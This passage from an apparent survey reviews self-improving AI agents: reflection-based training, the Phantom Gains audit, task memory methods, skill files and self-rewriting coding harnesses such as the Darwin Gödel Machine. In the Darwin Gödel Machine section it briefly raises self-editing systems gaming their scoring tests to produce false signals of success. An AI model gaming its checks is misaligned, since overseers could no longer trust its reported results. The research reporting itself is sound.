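Step 5 lets the finished agent work without feedback or retries. The baseline was GRPO with ten attempts per task. The new method got five first and five second attempts, so the budgets were about equal apart from the reflections. The tests were HotpotQA with a search tool and two grid puzzles whose rules the model had to discover. In FrozenLake it crosses a grid with hidden dangers, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto targets. The table gives the average final reward, where 1 is the maximum:

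| Model and task | GRPO | Full method | No stored reflections | No reflections at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

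Reflection accounts for only part of Qwen3-4B's jump from 0.06 to 0.87 on Sokoban. In the last column, the model retried without written reflections, with its first attempt and a general instruction to do better in its context, and that alone took it to 0.59. GRPO probably did so badly on Sokoban because every attempt failed in nearly every group. Still, both models scored higher on every task with written reflections than without them. On FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B scored lower when it retried without reflections than it did with GRPO, though Olmo-3-7B scored higher. The store of old reflections made little difference in most rows.

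Light and colleagues went further and removed the reward from the update. In their method, Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), an agent attempts a coding task and then explains which decision or assumption mattered, what the evidence was and when the lesson would apply. Training raises the probability of the explanation, given the attempt as context, but does not train the agent on its own actions. In one example, the agent had fixed a testing tool that left old records behind after a failed test. It explained that clearing the records on exit was right because the usual cleanup step did not run after an error.

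Qwen3.5-4B solved 44.2% of SWE-bench Verified before training. It solved 49.2% after 20 updates with ROFT and 48.0% after 40 updates with GRPO. The two methods differ by six problems out of 500, too few to rank them. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, the untrained model solved 23.9% and the GRPO-trained model solved 25.3%. The paper gives two figures for ROFT, 26.8% and 29.0%.

The difference in speed is clearer. ROFT reached 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified after 1.3 hours of training, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. GRPO was slower even though the training problems suited it, since the base model had solved each one at least once and failed it at least once in three tries.

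ROFT scored the same 49.2% when the explanations were written without the final verdict on each attempt. The agent had still seen error messages and the results of its own tests, so the finding is compatible with the poor record of self-correction without outside feedback.

*Agent-Reflex*, from October, trains agents to recover when tools fail. Its developers built 557 practice environments whose tools return errors modelled on 24,510 real ones. Nine models attempted the tasks, and an analyser model compared successful and failed attempts to extract 1,170 recovery rules. To make a training example, the system rewinds a failed attempt to just before its first mistake, adds the matching rule to the context and lets the agent continue. If the agent succeeds, the example goes into the training data with the rule removed. The agent then undergoes reinforcement learning in partly faulty environments,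 with an extra signal that favours the tokens it would be more likely to produce if the rule were in its context.

Qwen3-8B's average score on five tests of tool use rose from 40.2% to 58.6%. Prompting it with Reflexion gave 44.7%, and the best competing training method for a model of this size gave 53.6%. On tests with faulty tools and erratic users, its score rose from 12.3% to 29.1%. Some of the nine models were far larger than Qwen3-8B, with up to 284 billion weights, so the rules partly transfer knowledge from stronger models. The result is therefore a weaker case of self-improvement than ROFT, where a single model supplied everything.

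### More solutions or more frequent ones

All these gains are in pass@1 or something close to it. A higher pass@1 can mean that the model solves problems it could not solve before, or that it more reliably solves problems it already solved occasionally. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the untrained model solves about 93% of problems on average, and the trained model solves 50%.

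Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards fell behind their own base models when both had many attempts. Wu and colleagues argued that such training cannot make a model produce solutions that its base model would never produce. Yuan and colleagues traced the effect to a loss of variety in the model's answers. Liu and colleagues argued instead that training adds new solutions if it runs for long enough. This account of the dispute follows Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Phantom Gains*.

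Most of this evidence comes from mathematics without tools. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested agents instead, varying the number of attempts $k$ and the number of tool-use rounds $T$ allowed. They found that the lead of the agent trained with reinforcement learning over its base model grew with $k$, the reverse of the result in mathematics. Fine-tuning on matched example data reduced what the agent could solve. They concluded that the agent's own exploration caused the gain, since both methods used the same data.

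Agents might differ because their tasks can require many correct choices in a row. If a task takes four and the base model makes each with probability 0.1, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Training that raises each probability to 0.6 raises the success rate to 13%. The base model could already make each correct choice, but it would be unlikely to make all four in the same attempt, even if given a hundred attempts. The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts to allow.

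Training is useful even when it only makes existing successes more frequent. It uses the verifier beforehand, so a user who can't tell which attempt is correct still benefits. When an agent rewrites its harness but not its weights, the same question arises of whether it gains new abilities or only succeeds more often at what it could already do.

### The Phantom Gains audit

In August 2026, Xu and colleagues showed that a common test for new abilities can easily give false positives by chance. The test counts a problem as newly solved if the base model failed every sample and the trained model succeeded at least once. They ran the same Qwen3-8B model twice, with no training in between, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 128 samples per problem in each run. In the first run, the model failed every sample on 25 problems. In the second, it solved seven of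 those 25 (28%), each with only one correct sample. Requiring two successes lowered the false-positive rate but did not eliminate it.

Failing 128 times in a row shows only that the chance of success is probably below 2.3%. The same reasoning applies to ROFT, which Light and colleagues also trained on single tasks that the base model had failed all 64 times. After 40 updates, the agent solved one of these tasks in 1.75% of attempts and another in 3.29%. But a model with a constant success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, and one with a rate of 3.29% would do so about 12% of the time. The agent may have learned, but these results do not establish that the base model was unable to solve the tasks.

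For a sounder test, Xu and colleagues pooled 1,408 samples per problem from the untrained model and checked each problem for a statistically significant rise. They then compared several kinds of training on the same stream of problems. The last column covers the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 tries:

| Source of the training signal | Change in accuracy (points) | Rarely solved problems that improved |
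|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the model's own answers, three runs | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| The model's own correct answers, as in STaR | +1.8 | 2 |
| Majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 1 |
| Solutions from a larger model, three runs | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| No training | none | 0 |

The larger model's solutions helped with problems that self-training barely improved, and their advantage over self-training on those problems was greater than their higher overall gain would predict. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, there were too few improvements to tell the methods apart. The audit therefore supports the view that self-training mostly helps a model succeed more often on problems it can already solve, but it doesn't prove that self-training can do nothing else. The audit tested one model on mathematics problems,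 with three short rounds of training that adjusted only a small set of added weights. It doesn't contradict Zhai and Shao, because their agents could gather new information with tools.

Xu and colleagues also counted how many of 1,163 medium-difficulty problems a model went from usually solving to usually failing after training on its own correct answers. There were 106, even though the training raised the model's average accuracy by 5.6 points. In comparable checks of the untrained model, chance alone produced about eight such losses.

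## Memory carried from task to task (2023–2026)

Users of commercial models usually cannot change the weights, so they cannot train an agent on its own attempts. The agent can instead save what it has learned as text and read it during later tasks. Reflexion used saved text only when retrying the same task, while later methods are meant to produce lessons that also help with other tasks.

In the usual setting, tasks $q_1, \ldots, q_N$ arrive one at a time, and the agent cannot see the later ones. The weights stay fixed, and the memory $M$ starts empty. After task $i$, the harness updates it using the trajectory $\tau_i$ and a signal $r_i$ of whether the attempt succeeded:

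$$M_{i+1} = C(M_i, q_i, \tau_i, r_i).$$

The update rule $C$ is mostly a prompt instructing a language model to write down what it learned. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) class such memory as part of the harness. They note that changes to a harness are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. A person can also read the notes and delete bad ones.

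### How a lesson enters the memory

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM), give an example from a map website:

1. The agent starts with descriptions of basic actions such as clicking and typing. It completes a task that involves finding a place.
2. A separate model call reads the trajectory and judges whether the attempt succeeded. The system learns only from attempts that pass.
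3. The model extracts a reusable procedure, or workflow, and replaces details such as the name of the place with placeholders. Each step describes the page, the reasoning and the action.
4. The harness stores the result as "find a place by its name" and includes it in the context from then on.
5. A later task asks for a zip code. The agent follows the stored steps to find the place and works out the rest itself. This produces a longer workflow, "get the zip code of a place".

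The check in step 2 is the weak point, because if the judge accepts a failed attempt, the agent stores a faulty procedure and may follow it in every similar task.

### Rules, procedures, lessons and playbooks

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used a list of rules instead of a stream. The agent first practised on training tasks, retrying its failures with Reflexion. GPT-4 then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, and looked for habits shared by successes on different tasks. It could add rules to the list, edit them, or vote them up or down. A new rule started with a score of two, and the program deleted it if the score fell to zero. This gave some protection against rules drawn from a clumsy success.

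One rule was to consider an object's nature and typical use when searching for it. In the household game ALFWorld, the agent following this rule looked for a pan on the stove burners and found it at once, while a ReAct agent searched drawers and cabinets until it ran out of time.

The ExpeL agent had one attempt at each test task, with all the rules and the most similar successful trajectories in its context. On HotpotQA, it succeeded on 36% of tasks with the rules alone and 31% with the trajectories alone, compared with 28% for ReAct. The trajectories helped more in ALFWorld, where success depends on exact sequences of actions. There the agent succeeded on 55% of tasks with the trajectories alone and 50% with the rules alone. With both, ExpeL did about as well as Reflexion after three retries on HotpotQA, and better in ALFWorld. ExpeL had made its retries during practice, so it needed no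 success signal on the test tasks.

Part of the gain came from using a stronger model, GPT-4, to write the rules, while GPT-3.5 performed the tasks. When GPT-3.5 also wrote the rules, the HotpotQA score was 32% instead of 39%.

AWM stores procedures because many web tasks share the same steps. Wang and colleagues tested it on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. Many of these tasks come from the same template with different details, so an agent could improve its score by repeating a recent solution. On a subset with one task per template, AWM still solved 33.2%, compared with 20.5% for an agent without memory. However, the generalising in step 3 brought no measurable gain on WebArena. The agent solved 35.5% of tasks with model-written workflows and 35.6% when a simple program instead stored whole successful trajectories, after removing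 duplicates and invalid steps.

Wang and colleagues also turned workflows into tools that the agent could call in a single step. The agent used them in only 18.5% of tasks, and their fixed sequences of actions could not adapt when the page changed unexpectedly. For example, typing "New York" when booking a flight brings up a list of nearby airports, and a workflow that runs without input from the updated page cannot choose one.

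*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) kept lessons from failures as well as successes. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation of a strategy that worked or a mistake to avoid. Before a new task, the harness retrieves lessons from the most similar past tasks. On WebArena's shopping tasks, learning from successes alone gave a success rate of 46.5%, and adding failures raised it to 49.7%. AWM's success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it also learned from failures. A model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and it was right only 72.7% of the time. Simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results, and perfect labels gave the best results.

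On the same shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues compared adding memory with allowing more attempts. Without memory, an agent solved 39.0% of the tasks, and taking the best of five attempts raised this only to 42.2%. With ReasoningBank, the agent solved more than 42.2% in a single attempt per task and 55.1% with five. The extra attempts also gave the model more material to learn from.

A growing memory has to be edited. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier method in which the model rewrote its whole memory after every task. At step 60, the memory had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no memory. Zhang and colleagues called this context collapse.

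ACE prevents it by keeping the memory as a playbook of separate bullet points. Each point has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. After a task, one model call extracts lessons from the trajectory and another turns them into a few new or revised points. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole text.

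Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and sees whether the code runs. An agent that built its playbook during the test averaged 56.1%. Building a first version on training tasks raised this to 59.5%. On a test of labelling items in financial documents, learning from the correct answers raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7%, but learning without that feedback lowered it to 67.3%. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor in which the agent also revises its procedure for building the context. The successor reached higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many attempts.

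The table gives the main results that the developers of each method reported, in percent:

| Method | Test | Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 28.0 | 39.0 |
| ExpeL | ALFWorld | GPT-3.5 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| AWM | WebArena | GPT-4 | 23.5 | 35.5 |
| ReasoningBank | WebArena without maps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| ReasoningBank | WebArena without maps | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 |
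| ReasoningBank | WebArena without maps | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| ReasoningBank | SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| ACE | AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 59.5 |

AWM's baseline in the table is another group's published agent, which solved only 15.0% of tasks when it saw pages in the same format as AWM. When Ouyang and colleagues ran AWM on WebArena with the three newer models, it gained 3.6 points with the first, gained 0.9 with the second, and lost 0.9 with the third.

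### Skill files in deployed agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now load a related kind of stored knowledge, called skills. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the ones that look relevant. A person can write a skill before the agent has attempted anything, unlike the programs in Voyager's skill library, which the agent had written and tested.

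Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, later counted about two million skills in public collections, including some that appear in more than one. To measure whether skills help, they collected 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and office work. Most of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour. Each came with skills that people had selected, and a program checked the result. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without the skills.

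The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The open model GLM 5.1 rose from 32.7% to 58.4%, above the 51.5% that GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, scored without skills in the same harness. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 61.2% of tasks in the Claude Code harness and 53.1% in OpenHands.

Gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and much smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), probably because the models had already learned more about those fields in training. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the average score. On some of these, the skill prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better approach the model would have taken by itself.

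Short skills worked better than exhaustive ones. Compact and standard-length skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while comprehensive documentation added 0.7. This fits poorly with ACE's premise that models do better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out what matters. However, skills of different lengths came with different tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the pattern.

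The average gain probably overstates how much skills help in ordinary use. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also did not use irrelevant text of the same length as a control. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) objects that most evidence comes from skills hand-picked for each task, whereas a deployed agent has to choose from whatever its user has installed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that scores from different versions of SkillsBench are not directly comparable because the set of tasks has changed.

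Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills and then solve the tasks with only those. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, although the selected skills had raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes the agent never found the files it had written. In other cases, writing them took effort away from the task, or the files stated wrong information as fact. The agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so the result is stronger evidence against writing advice from general knowledge than against learning from past attempts.

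### The Salesforce re-evaluation

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, August 2026), from a team at Salesforce, tested how well learning from past attempts holds up. The team noted that earlier researchers had usually run the whole stream of tasks once, in the benchmark's order. They ran AWM and ReasoningBank three times in each condition and added two random orders, using a newer model, GPT-5-mini, in a better harness. To keep a faulty judge from distorting the results, they gave the memory-writing model the true outcome of each task, which should have made learning easier.

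Besides WebArena, they used VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks that require the agent to look at images, and SCUBA, with 267 tasks in software for managing customer relations. These are the average percentages of tasks solved:

| Test and order | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default order | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
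| VisualWebArena, default order | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| SCUBA, default order | 29.7 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

Without memory, the agent solved 55.3% of the 684 WebArena tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had used, slightly more than their best single-attempt score with ReasoningBank, 53.9%. The newer model and harness had therefore improved performance at least as much as memory had improved the older agents.

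In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena. If memory made no difference, three runs per condition would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). With three more runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, which is suggestive but still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

When Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank scored an average of 4.5 points below the agent without memory. They suspect that the default order had worked as a curriculum. In two of the three task sequences they plotted, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% after task 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks can collect sound lessons before it reaches the hard ones, but real users do not sort their requests this way. The comparison uses one no-memory score for all three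 orders, assuming that an agent without memory treats each task independently, which a shuffled run without memory would have tested.

Scores also usually varied more from run to run with memory. Ye and colleagues measured the standard deviation over three runs for 12 groups of tasks and two methods. It was higher with memory than without it in 17 of the 24 cases, lower in five and unchanged in two. On tasks involving GitLab, a code-sharing site, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Early luck can change what the agent stores, and therefore how it handles later tasks.

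The evidence that memory increases this variation is weaker than it looks from the count of 17, because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation and both methods shared the same baseline. In further WebArena tests of ReasoningBank, variation rose in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the runs differed a great deal with or without memory, so a single run is poor evidence for a gain of a few points.

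### Lessons that do not fit the environment

Ye and colleagues read part of ReasoningBank's memory to find out what had gone wrong. Many lessons were sensible in general but useless in this setting. The agent could only operate a browser, yet its notes repeatedly included advice to use an API, an interface through which programs exchange data directly. The prompt for writing lessons had not mentioned the restriction. Other notes included advice to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so the agent could be left waiting until its time ran out.

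Vague tasks and scoring errors led the agent to store irrelevant lessons. One WebArena task reads: "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." The correct response was to find a mouth guard in the online shop. The agent failed because it gave medical advice, then stored a lesson about asking for a patient's dental history and medications before suggesting treatment. In another task, a bug in the scoring program rejected the correct answer of $0.00 because it wasn't written as "0". The agent concluded that it should have checked whether the user had other accounts.

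An agent can also learn a bad lesson from a success. In one map task, the agent had to determine whether a car could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The directions page did not load properly, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL and calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula. It multiplied the result by 1.3 to allow for roads and correctly answered yes. The agent then stored this workaround as a robust fallback and used it in later tasks, where it was not always accurate enough. The earlier in a run the agent stored the formula, the more often it retrieved it, and an unsafe shortcut could spread in the same way.

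To test this explanation, Ye and colleagues gave the model that wrote the lessons three kinds of extra information: the scoring criteria for the finished task, reports of which clicks and entries had failed, and a clearer prompt that ruled out APIs and requests for confirmation. Together these raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, which the researchers calculated as recovering 31% of the loss. Both scores were still below the 54.8% of the agent without memory, so most of the problem has another cause, which they did not identify. The scoring criteria would also be hard to get in practice, because they can contain the correct answer, which a user who needs help with a task could not supply.

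### What remains of the reported gains

The newer model explains only part of the difference from the original results. Ye and colleagues also ran ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ouyang and colleagues had also used. The model's WebArena score rose from 49.0% to 51.0% with the tasks in their default order, a gain of 2 points compared with 7.2 in the original experiment. With the tasks shuffled, it fell to 48.0%. The two experiments used different harnesses, and the later one included the map tasks, on which memory had hurt GPT-5-mini. Even so, the original figure looks like a favourable case.

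Repeated attempts could improve success rates more than memory does. The GPT-5-mini agent without memory solved 54.8% of WebArena tasks per attempt, but it solved 65.4% at least once in three attempts. Achieving that higher rate requires a verifier to identify a successful attempt. Memory doesn't require a verifier when a user makes a request, but it raised the success rate by at most 1.5 points in the same experiment.

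Some memory methods still beat the agent without memory. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank stayed slightly ahead of it in all three orders. On SCUBA, the best method was Synapse, an older method that puts whole past trajectories into the context as examples. It solved 33.2% of tasks, 3.5 percentage points more than the agent without memory. One advantage of a recorded trajectory over written advice is that it contains only actions the agent could take in that environment.

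The re-evaluation did not cover ExpeL or ACE, and its main criticism applies less to them. ExpeL learned from one set of tasks and was scored on another, so the order of the test tasks could not affect its memory. Zhang and colleagues had already shuffled the test tasks for ACE, and AppWorld's error messages gave their agent the kind of feedback the web agents had lacked. Still, good tools for editing notes are not enough by themselves. Ye and colleagues tried a third method, in which the agent learned the true result of each task and could freely reorganise a folder of notes and skills. On office tasks such as managing calendars and email, the agent's overall score fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

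## Agents that rewrite their own code (2023–2026)

Stored notes change the model's input, but the harness still controls when they are retrieved, which tools the model has and when a run stops. The harness is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can also edit it.

### From proofs to tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest version of this idea in *Goedel Machines* in 2003. While a Gödel machine works on a task, a part called the proof searcher looks for formal proofs about the machine's own code. The machine makes a rewrite once it has proved that the change will raise its expected utility, taking into account the time further searching would take. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher. Each rewrite is globally optimal, within the limits Kurt Gödel established on what a formal system can prove.

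Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. For example, whether a test-running tool helps a coding agent depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool built for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms for proving how a language model will react to a new tool. It is much easier to add the tool and run the agent on sample tasks, although a change that helps on 60 problems may do nothing on the next 60.

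Testing also requires a way to evaluate the results. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but according to Ren and colleagues it depended on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules by hand. Benchmarks with automatic scoring, such as SWE-bench, can provide this evaluation without a person.

The first language-model systems of this kind differed in what they could edit:

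- The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), by Zelikman and colleagues in 2023, starts with an improver, a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some code. STOP then runs the improver on its own code. The model and the measure of success stay fixed.
- In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Hu and colleagues, a fixed meta-agent writes the code of new agents, tests them and uses the results to write better ones. It never edits itself.
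- *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) introduced SICA, which removes this division. The same agent solves programming tasks and edits its entire codebase, including its prompts. Its score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) began with one simple coding agent, which had a shell and an editing tool that could only show or replace whole files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, made the edits, and its weights never changed. Each of the 80 iterations produced one new agent:

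1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few working children.
2. OpenAI's o1, a separate model, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, along with the scoring tests and their results. It chooses one general improvement and describes it in the form of a GitHub issue.
3. The parent treats this issue as a coding task and implements the change in a copy of its own code.
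4. The program tests the new agent on 10 benchmark tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, an agent must solve over 40% of the first 10 to get the next 50.
5. Any agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

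For step 1, let $\alpha_i$ be the share of tasks agent $i$ solves and $n_i$ the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the program is more likely to choose the weaker agent. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of selection. This mattered on SWE-bench, where the line of descent leading to the best agent twice passed through a version that scored below its parent.

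Because o1 saw the scoring tests in step 2, it could have proposed changes that fitted particular answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this, but later cases showed that such systems can produce false signals of success.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

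Many of the changes resembled features that people had already built. Some let the agent view a file by line range and replace text without rewriting the whole file, similar to what SWE-agent's designers had chosen by hand in 2024. Other edits had the agent attempt a task several times and use another model call to pick the best solution. The better agents therefore tended to cost more to run, and a fair test of the new code has to account for the extra attempts.

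Three variants help to show where the gains came from. In one, the original agent made all the edits, as in ADAS. Another always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, as in SICA. The last had no archive and always edited the latest working version. These are the best scores on the subsets used during the search, in percent:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
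| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Searching over harnesses with a fixed editor produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement did not require a self-improving editor. Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit left the next one with a worse starting point. The evidence for these differences is thin, since the paper reports repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

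Zhang and colleagues ran other models in the rewritten harness to test whether it had been fitted to one model. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of tasks in the starting harness and 59.5% in the rewritten one, while OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 23.0% to 33.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than its predecessor in the starting harness, which suggests that the crude editing tool was limiting its performance.

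The harness that Zhang and colleagues evolved on Polyglot, with o3-mini solving the tasks, transferred poorly to other models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Much of the gain with o3-mini may have come from fixing problems specific to that model. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the starting score, but the one evolved on Polyglot solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks.

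The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Runs with a fixed editor or without an archive cost about $10,000 each, so the full system also cost more than twice as much as the versions it beat. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks using o3-mini.

The DGM could edit its tools, prompts and workflow, but not the model's weights, the rule for choosing parents, the archive, the benchmark or the step in which o1 read the logs and proposed a change.

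### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM is based on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also be better at editing itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 in a DGM run and 0.444 in a SICA run. Some mediocre agents had better descendants than some high-scoring agents did.

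Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), therefore chooses parents by the record of a whole lineage. Let $C(a)$ be agent $a$ and all its descendants. The score of the lineage is the share of all their tests that succeeded:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} n_{\text{success}}(a')}{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} \big(n_{\text{success}}(a') + n_{\text{failure}}(a')\big)}.$$

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests, but its children pass only 6 of 30. Agent B passes 4 of 10, and its children pass 18 of 30. A scores higher on its own, but together with its children it passes 30% of tests, while B and its children pass 55%, so HGM is more likely to build on B. HGM chooses partly at random, but less so as test results accumulate.

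HGM also runs tests one at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

The lineage score correlated with the later success of descendants at 0.778, after the researchers removed the test results that would have made the comparison circular. This correlation gives more weight to agents whose scores are based on more tests. The unweighted correlation was 0.512, not far above 0.444 for SICA and 0.406 for the DGM.

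All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks, and each could run up to 800 tests. HGM reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. Each score is only two tasks above the next, and SICA ran into repeated errors before using half of its tests. HGM's saving in computation is clearer, since it used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231.

In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Because the search had used these tasks, Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the tasks the two sets share. It solved 40.1%, while its ancestor solved 34.8% and SWE-agent, a harness designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model.

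Wang and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, perfect knowledge of a lineage's future would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes, among other things, that finding proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent's score matters. HGM can only estimate a lineage's future from past tests, so the theorem explains the choice of measure but does not guarantee good edits.

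Lineages can also share what they learn. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), two parents read each other's edits and failure logs before each writes a new version of itself. The best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a DGM-style search that produced a similar number of agents. The rise from the initial 20.0% is harder to interpret, because both searches switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 partway through. The DGM-style result is also low for Sonnet 4.5, since the much simpler mini-SWE-agent had scored higher with the older Claude Sonnet 4.

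### Hyperagents: an editable improvement procedure

An agent that gets better at coding may also get better at editing its own harness, since that is a coding task, but getting better at writing poetry brings no such benefit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore extended the DGM by putting two parts in one program: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program. The meta agent can also edit its own code, so the system can change how it looks for improvements.

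On coding, this brought no advantage. The full Polyglot score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the DGM's. The other tests were predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores on new tasks over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
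| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DGM that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
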